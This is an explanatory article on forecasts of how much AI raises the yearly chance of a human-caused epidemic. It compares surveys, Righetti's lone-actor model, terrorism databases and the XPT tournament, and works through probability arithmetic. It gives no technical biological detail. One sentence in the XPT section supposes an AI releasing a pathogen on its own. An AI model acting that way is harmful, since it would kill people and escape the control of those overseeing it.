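# Estimates of how much AI raises the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic

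## What the estimates measure

A human-caused epidemic begins when someone releases a disease agent on purpose or when one escapes from a laboratory. Large epidemics of this kind are so rare that nobody can calculate their yearly probability directly from past cases. Since 2023, researchers and forecasters have nonetheless tried to estimate that probability and how much AI raises it. They consider two kinds of AI system. Language models, such as Claude or GPT, are general-purpose and answer questions and carry out tasks in text. They might guide a person who lacks training in biology. Biological design tools are specialised models, trained on biological data, that predict or propose sequences or structures.

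Two results are the best known:

- In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, reported that the median expert in its survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.
- Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that the chance of an epidemic from a lone actor's attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0% a year if AI gave many more science graduates the skills for one.

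The two pairs look alike, and it is tempting to take the second as a confirmation of the first. They describe different events.

### Which epidemics count

In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and forecasting tournaments, asked about a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The cause could be a state programme, a terrorist group, one person or perhaps a laboratory accident. The Institute's summary of the survey does not define "human-caused", but *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, explains that the term covered both accidental and intentional releases in a later Institute survey on the same subject. The Institute probably meant the same in 2025, but that is an inference. The 2025 summary mentions only deaths, while the later survey counts an outbreak with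 at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages, so an outbreak that killed 20,000 people and closed borders for a year could qualify in the later survey.

Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, uses a lower death threshold and a much narrower set of perpetrators. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths (deaths beyond the number normally expected) within three years. The 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19 both exceed that threshold. The 2001 letter attacks in the United States would not count, because the agent in the envelopes did not spread from person to person. He includes only epidemics caused by a lone actor, meaning one person, or a group of up to five, who intends harm and takes no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than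 five members working on weapons of mass destruction. It also excludes accidents, which Righetti lists as a separate route to harm. His main results leave out economic damage. The dollar figure he attaches to them comes from putting a monetary value on each death, and he covers lost output and illness in an appendix.

So neither event contains the other, as a few invented cases make plain:

| Outbreak | Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Righetti |
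|---|---|---|
| Lone actor's attack, 50,000 deaths | No | Yes |
| Lone actor's attack, 200,000 deaths | Yes | Yes |
| Attack by a state, 200,000 deaths | Yes | No |
| Laboratory accident, 200,000 deaths | Probably | No |

Other forecasting exercises define the event differently. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's public question, *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence*, covers both accidents and attacks, and includes epidemics among animals and plants. A crop disease could therefore resolve it as "yes" without any human deaths. The organism must be engineered, however, so the escape of an unmodified natural strain would not count. An earlier forecasting tournament, the XPT, which *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reviews, asked separately about laboratory escapes and the use of bioweapons, with thresholds of 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. An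 estimate from any of these exercises is hard to interpret without knowing who can cause the event, how many must die, and whether accidents count.

### A chance per year

An annual probability is the chance that at least one event of the stated kind happens in a given year. At 0.3% a year, one would expect about three years in a thousand to have such an event, and at 1.5%, about fifteen.

If the annual probability is p, the chance of at least one event in n years is one minus the chance that every year passes without one, or 1 − (1 − p)^n. An annual probability of 1.5% gives 1 − 0.985^10, or about 14%, over ten years, and 0.3% gives about 3%. Multiplying the annual probability by the number of years gives nearly the same answer as long as the product is small (15% instead of 14%), but the result is too high over longer spans. At 1.5% a year, the chance over fifty years is 53%, while multiplication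 would give 75%.

The formula assumes that the probability stays the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Neither assumption is safe here. AI systems change from month to month, defences against misuse may too, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked only about 2028. The 14% is meant to show how large 1.5% a year is, and nobody has given it as a forecast for a decade.

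Some forecasts give the chance of an event "by 2030" or "by 2050", which has to be converted to a yearly figure. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this for forecasts with several end dates, so readers can see whether the forecasters expect the danger to grow. For example, a forecaster might give 2% by the end of 2030 and 10% by the end of 2050. If no event occurs by the end of 2030, the chance over the next twenty years is 0.08 divided by 0.98, about 8.2%, or roughly 0.42% a year.

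Some questions, including some in the XPT, ask for the expected number of events rather than the chance of at least one. The two are nearly equal when events are rare. For example, a 1.5% yearly probability over ten years gives 0.15 expected events and a 14% chance of at least one.

### Absolute and relative increase

A rise in the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5% is a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points. The chance of a year without such an epidemic falls from 99.7% to 98.5%. These figures all describe the same change, but "fivefold" makes it sound largest.

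Which estimate shows the larger increase depends on whether the increase is relative or absolute. Righetti's estimate rises by a larger factor than the survey's (about sevenfold) but by fewer percentage points (roughly 0.9). The absolute increase is the right one for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because multiplying it by the deaths in an epidemic gives the expected additional deaths per year. The relative increase better reflects how strongly the estimator thinks AI affects the specific risk being estimated.

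A relative increase also depends on which causes are included in the baseline, the annual probability without the AI capability under discussion. Suppose, hypothetically, that laboratory accidents made up two thirds of a 0.3% baseline and that AI had no effect on them. If the total rose to 1.5%, the deliberate part would have risen from 0.1% to 1.3%, which is a thirteenfold increase even though the total rose fivefold. The Institute's factor of five and Righetti's factor of seven therefore don't show that the two estimates nearly agree.

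### Forecasts with an "if" in them

The higher number in each pair is conditional on AI reaching a capability threshold, a stated result that is taken to change the risk once an AI system achieves it. In the Institute's survey, experts were asked to suppose that AI reached a stated test score in the first quarter of 2026, and then to forecast the risk in 2028. Righetti assumes two kinds of result. In a trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who complete demanding laboratory work by 10 percentage points, and a panel of judges finds the plans that graduates draw up with AI satisfactory. He also assumes that nobody has put new safeguards in place, because he wants to help decision-makers judge how valuable safeguards would be. The survey's experts were presumably free to expect that companies and governments would have reacted by 2028.

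The lower numbers also measure different things. Righetti's baseline comes from a model that leaves out AI assistance. The Institute's is an unconditional forecast, so it already includes the chance each expert gave to AI becoming dangerous in time. If an expert holds both of the survey's figures and thinks the test result 10% likely, the 1.5% contributes 0.15 percentage points to her overall 0.3%, and the other 0.15 points must come from the 90% of cases in which AI falls short. Her probability without the capability is therefore about 0.17%, and the capability multiplies the risk by nine. She could not consistently think the test result more than 20% likely, because the 1.5% would then contribute more than 0.3 points on its own.

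Retellings of the estimate can easily drop its condition. Perrigo (2025), in *In the Loop*, a column in TIME, wrote that AI developments could mean human-caused pandemics are "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". He had some basis for this, since the Institute reported that an AI system had already met the condition. But the experts compared two versions of 2028, not one year with the next. Applying their answer to the present also assumes that they would keep the same estimate after seeing the actual test result and what else came with it. A test score can lead a forecaster to raise an estimate because the tested skill is itself dangerous, or because the score shows that AI in general is advancing faster than the forecaster thought, and the conditional estimate does not separate these two reasons.

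### Medians and means

Most of the published figures are medians, meaning half the answers lie above and half below. When answers are as skewed as these, the median and the mean can differ widely. If nine forecasters say 0.1% and a tenth says 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 1.09%. Surveyors prefer the median because one careless answer cannot change it much, but this also limits the influence of a lone forecaster who has good reason for alarm.

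The ratio of two medians can also differ from every expert's own ratio. Suppose one expert's estimate goes from 0.1% to 1.5%, another's stays at 0.3%, and a third's goes from 1% to 2%. The median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the individual estimates change by factors of fifteen, one and two. The Institute's survey may look nothing like this, but a fivefold rise in its median doesn't show that the median expert thinks the risk rises fivefold.

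The same gap opens inside a single person's uncertainty. A forecaster who finds annual rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally believable has a median of 0.1%, but the probability she should give to an event next year is the average of the three, 0.37%. With deaths the difference grows, because a few enormous epidemics account for much of the average. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, put the long-run toll of respiratory pandemics at 2.5 million deaths a year on average, although most years have no such pandemic. (Their figure is not an estimate of human-caused risk.)

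"Expected deaths" ordinarily means the average number of deaths over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Righetti uses the phrase, but his central figures appear to be medians of his simulations. His summary chart plots the 50th percentile, and multiplying his baseline probability by his central estimate of deaths per epidemic gives nearly twice the expected deaths he reports. If so, the true averages would be higher than his reported figures.

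### Wider access and a higher ceiling

These estimates can include two effects of AI. It might let more people do what trained experts already can, and it might let the most capable people do what nobody could before. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) roughly links the first effect to language models, which offer information and planning, and the second to AI biological tools, which might help create something new. Righetti similarly distinguishes spreading known skills from extending what the most capable people can do.

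Wider access and a higher ceiling affect different parts of the calculation. Wider access increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, and therefore the expected number of attempts, even if the share who want to stays tiny. Researchers measure this as uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with other sources, such as the internet. A higher ceiling matters most for people who are already skilled, including those in state programmes, and it may show up in how far an outbreak spreads and how many people it kills. An annual probability may not reflect that, because an attack that kills two million people instead of 200,000 still counts as one epidemic above the threshold, even though expected deaths rise.

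Both opening results are mainly about wider access. The Institute asked about language models, and Righetti's rise to 1.0% leaves out any AI help with discovering new viruses. He therefore suggests reading his estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of a given capability.

The two routes are becoming harder to separate. A language model can guide a beginner through the use of a specialised tool, which widens access and raises the ceiling at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own) that may increasingly coordinate several biological tools in one project, from scientific reasoning to automated laboratory work. An estimate that treats the routes separately and adds up the results could miss their combined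 effect.

### Where the numbers come from

Estimators draw on several kinds of evidence. Historical counts show how often people have caused outbreaks or tried to, though they contain few events of the relevant size. When an event has no historical record, some researchers use the rate of a similar one, called a reference class. Researchers also survey subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, for their judgement, and may also ask them for conditional forecasts. In a decomposition model, researchers split the event into factors, estimate each one and multiply the estimates. Righetti's model has six factors, from the number of possible actors to the number of deaths. Trials with novices measure uplift directly, but only for tasks that the organisers can safely set. Separately published estimates can share evidence. Righetti took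 some of the evidence for his factors from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, so his estimate and the institute's are not independent.

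## What the historical record says about the rate before AI

No deliberate epidemic since 1945 is confirmed to have killed more than 10,000 people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on setting limits for AI capabilities, contrasts this lack of cases with computer security, where analysts can correct a poor estimate using breach reports and simulated attacks. For biological attacks, they can only estimate how a hypothetical attacker would have fared. The paper calls the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks "effectively zero", but having no recorded events is also consistent with many probabilities above zero.

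### Estimating a rate from no events

If the annual probability, p, was the same in each of the 80 years since 1945, the chance of no event in that period was (1 − p)^80. That chance is 5% when p is 3.7% and smaller when p is higher, so 3.7% is the 95% upper bound on p, given that no event occurred. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of years, gives almost the same answer (3/80, or 3.75%).

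The bound rules out high rates but doesn't give a single estimate. To get one, a Bayesian statistician starts with a prior, a spread of belief over possible rates before seeing the data, and updates it on the 80 years without an event. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known in advance, has the same effect as adding one year and half an event to the record. The estimate is then 0.5/81, or about 0.6% a year.

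The 0.6% estimate depends more on the prior than on the historical record. Its 90% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 90% probability) runs from about 0.0025% to 2.4%, nearly a thousandfold. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives 1/82, or 1.2%. The estimate also depends on whether epidemics are divided by who causes them. With the same historical record, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.6% when applied once to all deliberate epidemics, but about 1.9% in total when applied separately to those caused by states, organised groups and lone actors, at 0.6% each.

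The estimated rate also depends on the starting year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, draw on histories of state biological warfare from 1915 to 2000. These include a Japanese attack in China during the Second World War that led to a regional outbreak and an estimated 30,000 deaths. A count that starts in 1915 therefore contains one deliberate epidemic in about 110 years, or 0.9% a year, and a count that starts in 1945 contains none. A wartime state programme may tell us little about peacetime, and partly for that reason Millett and Snyder-Beattie halve their estimate of how often states use such weapons, from 20% to 10% a year. But counting only recent decades leaves a shorter record. With no such epidemic in the 35 years since 1990, the upper bound rises to 8.2% and the Jeffreys estimate to 1.4%.

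### Counting a disputed outbreak

If accidents count, the record may not be empty. Righetti lists the influenza pandemic of 1977 as a potential accidental release; the virus closely resembled strains from the 1950s. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, with a laboratory accident as one of the contending explanations. Each outbreak that a forecaster accepts as human-caused moves the estimate a long way:

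| Outbreaks counted since 1945 | Events divided by years | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% (upper bound 3.7%) | 0.6% |
| One | 1.25% | 1.9% |
| Two | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Counting one event still leaves large uncertainty, since a conventional 95% interval around the 1.25% runs from about 0.03% to 7%. A forecaster would also have to decide how many more deaths the 1977 outbreak caused than an ordinary influenza season.

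A forecaster who gives COVID-19 a 25% chance of a laboratory origin can count it as a quarter of an event, which raises the Jeffreys estimate from 0.6% to 0.9%. But if the 25% already rests on an assumed rate of laboratory accidents, the calculation counts that assumption twice. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) avoids a similar problem when estimating the yearly chance that a virus of this family passes naturally into people and causes an epidemic. It bases the estimate on one known case in twenty years, the SARS epidemic of 2003, and leaves out COVID-19 because its origin is the question at issue.

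The main dispute over both outbreaks is whether they were natural or accidental, so the answer affects the count of human-caused epidemics but not the count of deliberate ones, which has been zero since 1945. Righetti's baseline for lone actors is therefore unaffected. The Forecasting Research Institute's question probably did include accidents, and a forecaster who accepted just one of the two outbreaks as human-caused would start from 1.25%, about four times the survey's median answer.

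Another way to estimate the rate is to start from the risk of laboratory accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual probability of a global pandemic from an accident in one kind of high-risk research in the United States. They double it to allow for deliberate misuse and multiply by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. Even 0.8% is lower than the rate implied by counting a single outbreak. Both estimates could be right, because the assessment leaves out accidents in other kinds of work.

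### What the attack databases contain

Attempts and small attacks are less rare than human-caused epidemics, and several researchers have catalogued them. For *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, which he later revised to cover the whole twentieth century, Carus (1998) searched open sources for every illicit use of biological agents. He found 54 alleged terrorist cases and could substantiate 27, of which 13 were threats or hoaxes. In the other 14, the terrorists had at least taken an interest in biological agents. In eight of those cases they acquired an agent, and in five of the eight they used it or tried to. The only case that led to verified illness was in 1984, when members of a religious commune in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning, and none of them died.

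Eight acquisitions from 14 cases is a success rate of 57%, which Righetti considers too high. Acquisitions are easier to notice than failures, so failures are more likely to be missing from the record.

The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) database at the University of Maryland is much larger. Righetti counts 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts (21%).

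The database counts a plot as an attempt once a group discusses using an agent, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a site on defence and security. A conversation therefore counts as much as months of work, which lowers the measured success rate. The database also leaves out failures that never came to light, which raises the rate, and nobody knows which error is larger. Righetti notes in an appendix that only 13 of the 48 cases involved anything other than toxins, which are poisons made by living things and cannot spread from one person to another.

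*Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025), a report by one of the database's maintainers, gives the latest totals: 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of those 284 used a biological agent, and since 2011 the only biological agents used have been toxins. Binder also finds that the people involved generally have little skill or experience in chemistry or biology.

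The counts partly depend on how much journalists and courts publish in each country. Binder's team used only open sources, not restricted government files or interviews with investigators. The United States accounts for 21% of all events and for 35% in a companion database of individual perpetrators, which he attributes mainly to the openness of its courts. Of the 24 reported events in China, one group carried out 22 in a single year. The counts for past years also change as researchers search further. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) described an earlier version of the database with 517 events up to 2017. The current total is 76 higher, but no year since 2017 has had more than ten events, so at least six of the additions must date from 2017 or before.

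A separate, much smaller file holds the 71 purely criminal cases. These cases matter for a baseline of lone actors because individuals committed 87% of them and Righetti's definition requires only that the person intend harm. All the biological cases in this file involved toxins too.

### Nine deaths in fifty years

In *Bioterrorism*, Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022) searched a different source, the Global Terrorism Database, for attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. They found 33, with nine deaths and 806 injuries. A single suspected perpetrator accounted for most of the attacks, so the 33 represent far fewer than 33 independent decisions to attack. The letter attacks of 2001 caused five of the nine deaths, and the Oregon poisoning, if it is included in the count, caused more than nine tenths of the injuries.

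The nine deaths in fifty years came from attacks with agents that don't spread between people, so they are little evidence of how many people a biological attack could kill. Such agents can kill only the people whom the attacker directly exposes. With a transmissible disease, the first infections may be a small part of the total, which depends on how the outbreak develops. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give an average of 330 casualties for a series of wartime attacks on towns in China, compared with 30,000 deaths in the case where an outbreak followed.

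The small attacks show that a few people are willing to harm strangers with biological agents, and that most of them choose something simple and handle it badly. People who fail with easier agents should fail more often with harder ones. But the record contains almost no evidence about how a skilled person with a transmissible agent would fare, and an estimate of the baseline rate of epidemics depends on that case.

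Some researchers estimate the chance of large attacks by extrapolating from small ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a power law, a formula in which the chance of an attack falls by a constant factor for each tenfold rise in deaths. For biological and chemical terrorism, they assume a factor of about three and one attack a year. They were studying the risk of human extinction, but the same formula gives about a 1% chance per year of an attack with more than 10,000 deaths and about 0.3% for one with more than 100,000.

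The formula behind these baselines fits smaller attacks poorly. It implies that about ten of 33 attacks should have killed ten or more people each, but the 33 together killed nine. The comparison is a little unfair, since the formula describes attacks that kill at least one person and many of the 33 killed nobody. But in that case, one lethal attack a year is too high a starting rate, and the extrapolated figures should be lower too.

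A borrowed rate can be off by much more. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes a way to score how dangerous a language model's answers are. The method requires an estimate of how often someone would attempt an attack, and the paper uses the number of mass murders in 2017, 30. Tin and colleagues' count works out at 0.66 biological attacks a year, so the choice of reference class alone multiplies the result by about 45. Hardly any mass murderers have tried to kill with a disease, although they resemble biological attackers in their willingness to kill.

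### Low intent or missing means

Sceptics take the record as evidence that few people want to cause an epidemic and that doing so is very hard. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a teaching text on nonproliferation, says that few terrorists have considered biological agents, fewer have seriously tried to develop them, and fewer still have tried to use them. It judges the risk of a sophisticated attack with mass deaths to be low. Righetti collects the reasons experts give. Most terrorists want attention for a cause rather than the highest possible death toll, and bombs get it more easily. An infectious disease might also kill the attacker's own side, and al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists to weapons that don't spread.

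The trend since about 2000 supports this reading. Ideologically motivated CBRN events in Binder's data have generally declined, while, according to some of the accounts Righetti collects, laboratory protocols became simpler and training easier to find. If many people had been held back only by a lack of ability, attempts should have gone up.

The first reply is that many plots go unrecorded. *Breaking taboos*, a study of insurgents' interest in CBRN weapons, notes that the Global Terrorism Database leaves out plots altogether. The Maryland database includes plots, but only those that became public. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving one toxin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told him that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. Binder notes that 12 of the 32 plots that perpetrators are known to have abandoned led to a plot with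 conventional weapons, and suggests that other successful bombers may have considered a CBRN attack first without anyone finding out.

This is a good argument that there were more attempts than the databases show, but it affects the baseline much less, because an epidemic with 10,000 deaths can't stay secret as a plot can. Its cause might stay hidden, and Carus notes that nearly all bioterrorists try to conceal what they have done. If there were thirty times as many attempts as the databases show, and still no epidemic, then each attempt was about thirty times less likely to succeed, and the estimated rate of epidemics is the same. But many incompetent attempts would give AI more room to raise that rate than a few competent ones would, if AI mainly supplies competence.

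A second reply is that terrorism comes in waves. Binder traces the main surges in CBRN attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Waves make an average misleading for any particular year. If one year in ten carries a 5% risk and the others none, the long-run average is 0.5%, which is too high for nine of the years and ten times too low for the tenth.

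But cases also decline after a peak, so extrapolating from the peak gives too high a rate. Carus wrote at the end of the 1990s, the decade that supplied 19 of his 27 substantiated cases. He saw growing interest and thought it increasingly likely that some group would become able to cause mass casualties. The decline in Binder's data begins at about that time. Carus also reports that only three of the 12 terrorist cases in an early version of his list came from the 1990s, so part of the apparent surge came from finding more cases.

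The evidence is mixed on whether COVID-19 started a new wave of interest in biological attacks by showing what an epidemic can do. Righetti cites research suggesting that the pandemic did not make biological weapons more prominent for Islamic State or al-Qaeda, but Tin and colleagues note that extremist groups urged people to spread the virus deliberately.

The most important reply for AI is that some people wanted a catastrophe but lacked the means. Carus found abundant evidence of this, including Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E., a small group that hoped to kill most of humanity so that it could start again. Rose Hadshar, whose work Righetti draws on, reviewed organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons since 1970 and judged which might have sought a pandemic agent if biology had been more accessible. She found one strong case and six possible ones, and weighted them to a total of about two and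 a half, or one every 22 years.

Hadshar's count depends on guesses about what people would have done in different circumstances, but it shows how large an effect must be for the record to test it. The fall in attempts is evidence against a large reserve of would-be attackers waiting for better tools, but it is very weak evidence against one more serious attempt every twenty years or so, because nobody could detect such a change in data this sparse. If one in ten of those extra attempts succeeded, they alone would add about 0.5 percentage points to the yearly probability, more than either of the published baselines. After the attacks of 2001, the terrorism researcher Adam Dolnik made the general point that the absence of a mass-fatality CBRN attack so far does not rule out one in the future.

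### How wide a range fits the record

One way to compare baselines is to calculate how likely each makes the past 80 years without a confirmed deliberate epidemic. At 0.15% a year, Righetti's baseline for lone actors, the chance of 80 years without one is 89%. At 1.5% it is still 30%. The record is therefore only about three times as likely under the lower figure, and a moderately strong opinion about terrorists' skills or motives could reasonably outweigh that difference. At 5% a year the chance is below 2%, and at 10% it is about one in 4,500.

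The historical record is hard to reconcile with claims that, before AI, a deliberate epidemic could be expected within a decade or two, but it sets no lower limit on the rate. For deliberate epidemics by any actor, it is consistent with a yearly probability from well under 0.1% to almost 4%, and the case for the bottom of that range has to come from arguments about motive and difficulty. If accidents count, a forecaster who accepts that people caused one or two of the disputed outbreaks will estimate between about 1% and 3% a year.

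One can try to narrow the range for lone actors by taking their share of the total rate. Individuals account for 14% of all events in the Maryland database and, in Righetti's count, for 48 of the 130 that involve biological agents. Applying those shares to the Jeffreys estimate of 0.6% gives between 0.09% and 0.23% a year. Righetti's estimate of 0.15% falls in the middle of that range, but this is weak support for it, because the 0.6% came largely from the choice of prior and the shares come mainly from people who sought poisons. Waiting for more data would not help much either, because ten more years without a deliberate epidemic would lower the Jeffreys estimate only from 0.62% to 0.55%.

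## What experts and forecasters said before they were asked about AI

The historical record is consistent with almost any yearly rate of deliberate epidemics below 4%, so people who want a narrower range have to rely on judgement. Several groups asked experts or forecasters about biological attacks before anyone asked how AI would change the risk.

### Two surveys of security experts

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in nonproliferation and national security, and 85 replied. He asked them to estimate, among other things, the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reported a median of 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. The means were much higher,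 at 19.7% and 32.6%.

The five-year median of 10% works out to 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.1% a year. The ten-year median works out to 2.2% a year, so the two are consistent. The means imply about 4% a year.

Individual answers to the five-year question ranged from zero to more than 75%, with three respondents at each extreme. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, used Lugar's charts to reconstruct the answers to all eight questions about attacks (nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological, over five and ten years). The type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation, so the answers presumably depended far more on who was replying than on what Lugar had asked. Many respondents also seem to have written 50%, which can be a way of saying "I don't know". Lugar's charts group all answers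 between zero and 10% together, so a reader can't tell 5% from 0.05%.

Booker and colleagues write that no such attack has happened since. As the five years ran out, Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on arms control, suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the estimates to be valid. But the absence of an attack is only weak evidence against an estimate as low as 10%. Someone who had said 1% would have given the actual outcome a 99% chance instead of 90%, so the outcome favours the 1% estimate by a factor of only 1.1. It favours that estimate by a factor of about four or more over those of the three people who said more than 75%.

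Booker and colleagues also test the forecasts against the longer period since 2005 and judge them poor. If the median five-year risk had applied to each of the four periods up to 2025, the chance of no attack would have been 0.9^4, or 66%. With the mean risk, it would have been 42%. Both probabilities are too high for the absence of an attack to refute the forecasts, which extended only to 2015.

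Righetti, for example, cites a better-known figure from the survey, a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Booker and colleagues could not find a combination of the published results that produced it. It may come from treating the four risks as independent and combining their medians, which gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.75, or 48%. Lugar warned, though, that the risks were not independent. Radiological attacks contribute the most to the 48%, so it is a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack. In 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress called a terrorist attack with some weapon of mass destruction "more likely than not" by the end of 2013. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* says the commission's report arguably did not substantiate this.

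Lugar cautioned that his survey was not a scientific poll. He chose experts whose opinions he valued, and he had spent years promoting nonproliferation programmes. Later writers often left out this caution. A citation review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes a paper that presents the survey's 32.6% figure as the chance of a biological attack on the United States, though the question named no country.

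Ten years after Lugar, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) used a more careful method, the Delphi study, in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*. They argued that anyone analysing the security risks of biological research must first establish how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security. They put two rounds of questions to 59 experts in biology and security, including a question about a large-scale biological attack within ten years. The experts answered anonymously, saw a summary of the group's answers and then answered again, which let them learn from each other without simply deferring to the most senior person.

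In *Assessing the Biological Threat*, a talk at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, Boddie (2015) described the result as "large disagreement" about the threat. The experts did tend to rate an attack by a state as less likely than one by terrorists or other non-state actors, and the difference was statistically significant. However, a state caused the only deliberate epidemic in the record since 1915.

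### A tournament with precise questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, defined its events much more carefully. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Institute recruited the superforecasters with the forecasting company Good Judgment, and the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. The Institute believes this group was probably more worried about catastrophes than biosecurity specialists in general.

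The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for forecasting accurately and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first forecast individually. They later joined teams, discussed their forecasts and wrote a joint account of the arguments on each side.

The organisers kept questions about biological catastrophe and extinction out of these discussions because written arguments might have spread dangerous information. Participants answered them in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, which would now be about 800 million people. In the final survey, the median probability of a catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen was 0.8% among superforecasters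 and 3% among biorisk experts. Only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed that survey. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives 2100 as the end date for the extinction question, and the catastrophe question presumably had the same one.

XPT participants forecast the expected number of attacks with biological weapons by 2050, separately for states and non-state actors. The table shows the sum of the two medians, which only approximates the total because medians don't add exactly.

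| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks killing at least 1,000 people, by 2050 | 2 events | 3.4 events | 6.9% and 11.4% |
| Attacks killing at least 100,000 people, by 2050 | 0.19 events | 0 events | 0.67% and 0% |
| Engineered pathogen killing over 1% of humanity, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 0.05% and 0.14% |
| Engineered pathogen killing at least 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% | 0.010% and 0.039% |

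The yearly figures in the last two rows assume that the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from the end of 2022 to 2100. For example, a total risk of 0.8% becomes 1 − (1 − 0.008)^(1/78), or 0.010% a year. The first two rows cover 28 years. Two expected events in 28 years average 0.071 a year, and if attacks occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.071), or 6.9%.

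Both groups expected attacks killing at least 1,000 people to be far more frequent than they have been. The Institute counts one such case since 1900, Japan's use of biological weapons in China, which works out to about 0.8% a year. The superforecasters' rate is roughly nine times that, and the experts' is about fifteen times.

The superforecasters expected about one-eleventh as many attacks when the death threshold was a hundred times higher, which is a drop by a factor of a little over three for each tenfold rise. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a factor close to this for biological and chemical terrorism. The superforecasters also expected states to be responsible for most of the largest attacks, with 0.15 events by 2050 compared with 0.038 for non-state actors.

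The biorisk experts' answers are harder to reconcile. A 0.14% yearly chance of an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, adds up to nearly 4% by 2050. Yet the experts' median forecast for the number of attacks killing even 100,000 people by then was zero. The two answers are consistent if the experts expected nearly all of the danger to come from accidents or to arrive after 2050. The Institute suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of specific routes, or that they had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. Some experts may also have given the most likely number of attacks, which is zero, when the question asked for the average.

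On a separate question about accidents, superforecasters expected 0.68 laboratory escapes killing at least 1,000 people by 2050, and biorisk experts expected 0.5. Both forecasts work out to roughly 2% a year. The Institute planned to count each outbreak of disputed origin as a fraction of an event, based on a panel's probability that it escaped from a laboratory.

### Reasons for the forecasts, and the effect of debate

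Superforecasters and biorisk experts gave similar median probabilities for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen, 1% and 0.85% respectively. The experts' medians were higher on the other questions about natural pathogens, at 8.14% against 3.63% for the death of over 1% of humanity and 0.01% against 0.0018% for extinction. The gap was wider for engineered pathogens, and it grew with the size of the disaster. The experts' median was 2.6 times the superforecasters' for the death of over 1% of humanity, nearly four times for a catastrophe, and a hundred times for extinction (1% against 0.01%).

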